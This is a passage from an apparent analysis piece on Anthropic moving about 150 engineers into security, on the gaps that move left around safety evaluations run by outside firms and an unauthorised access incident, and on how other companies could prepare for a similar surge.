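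The drive also did not properly cover safety evaluations, especially those that outside firms ran, and Anthropic checked only a sample of the records from most evaluations afterwards. The unauthorised access that it disclosed in July had occurred in this part of its work. The company says its internal security did not contribute to those incidents, which is true in the sense that an outside firm had left an internet connection open. But a surge strengthens only the areas to which managers send people, and 150 more engineers would not have helped if nobody had thought to check the evaluations.

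Anthropic set the criteria and judged the results itself, so its account is better evidence of how fast it made the move than of how much safer the company became. The speed is still encouraging. The engineers already knew the company's systems, nobody had to recruit or vet them, and their ordinary product work had paid their salaries until the company needed them. The company could also order the move on its own, and did so almost four months before it disclosed the unauthorised access.

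Other companies could prepare for the same move at low cost by deciding in advance which product teams would go and having those engineers spend a week or two each year with the security staff. The engineers would learn which systems matter most, and the security team would find out how many newcomers it can supervise at once.
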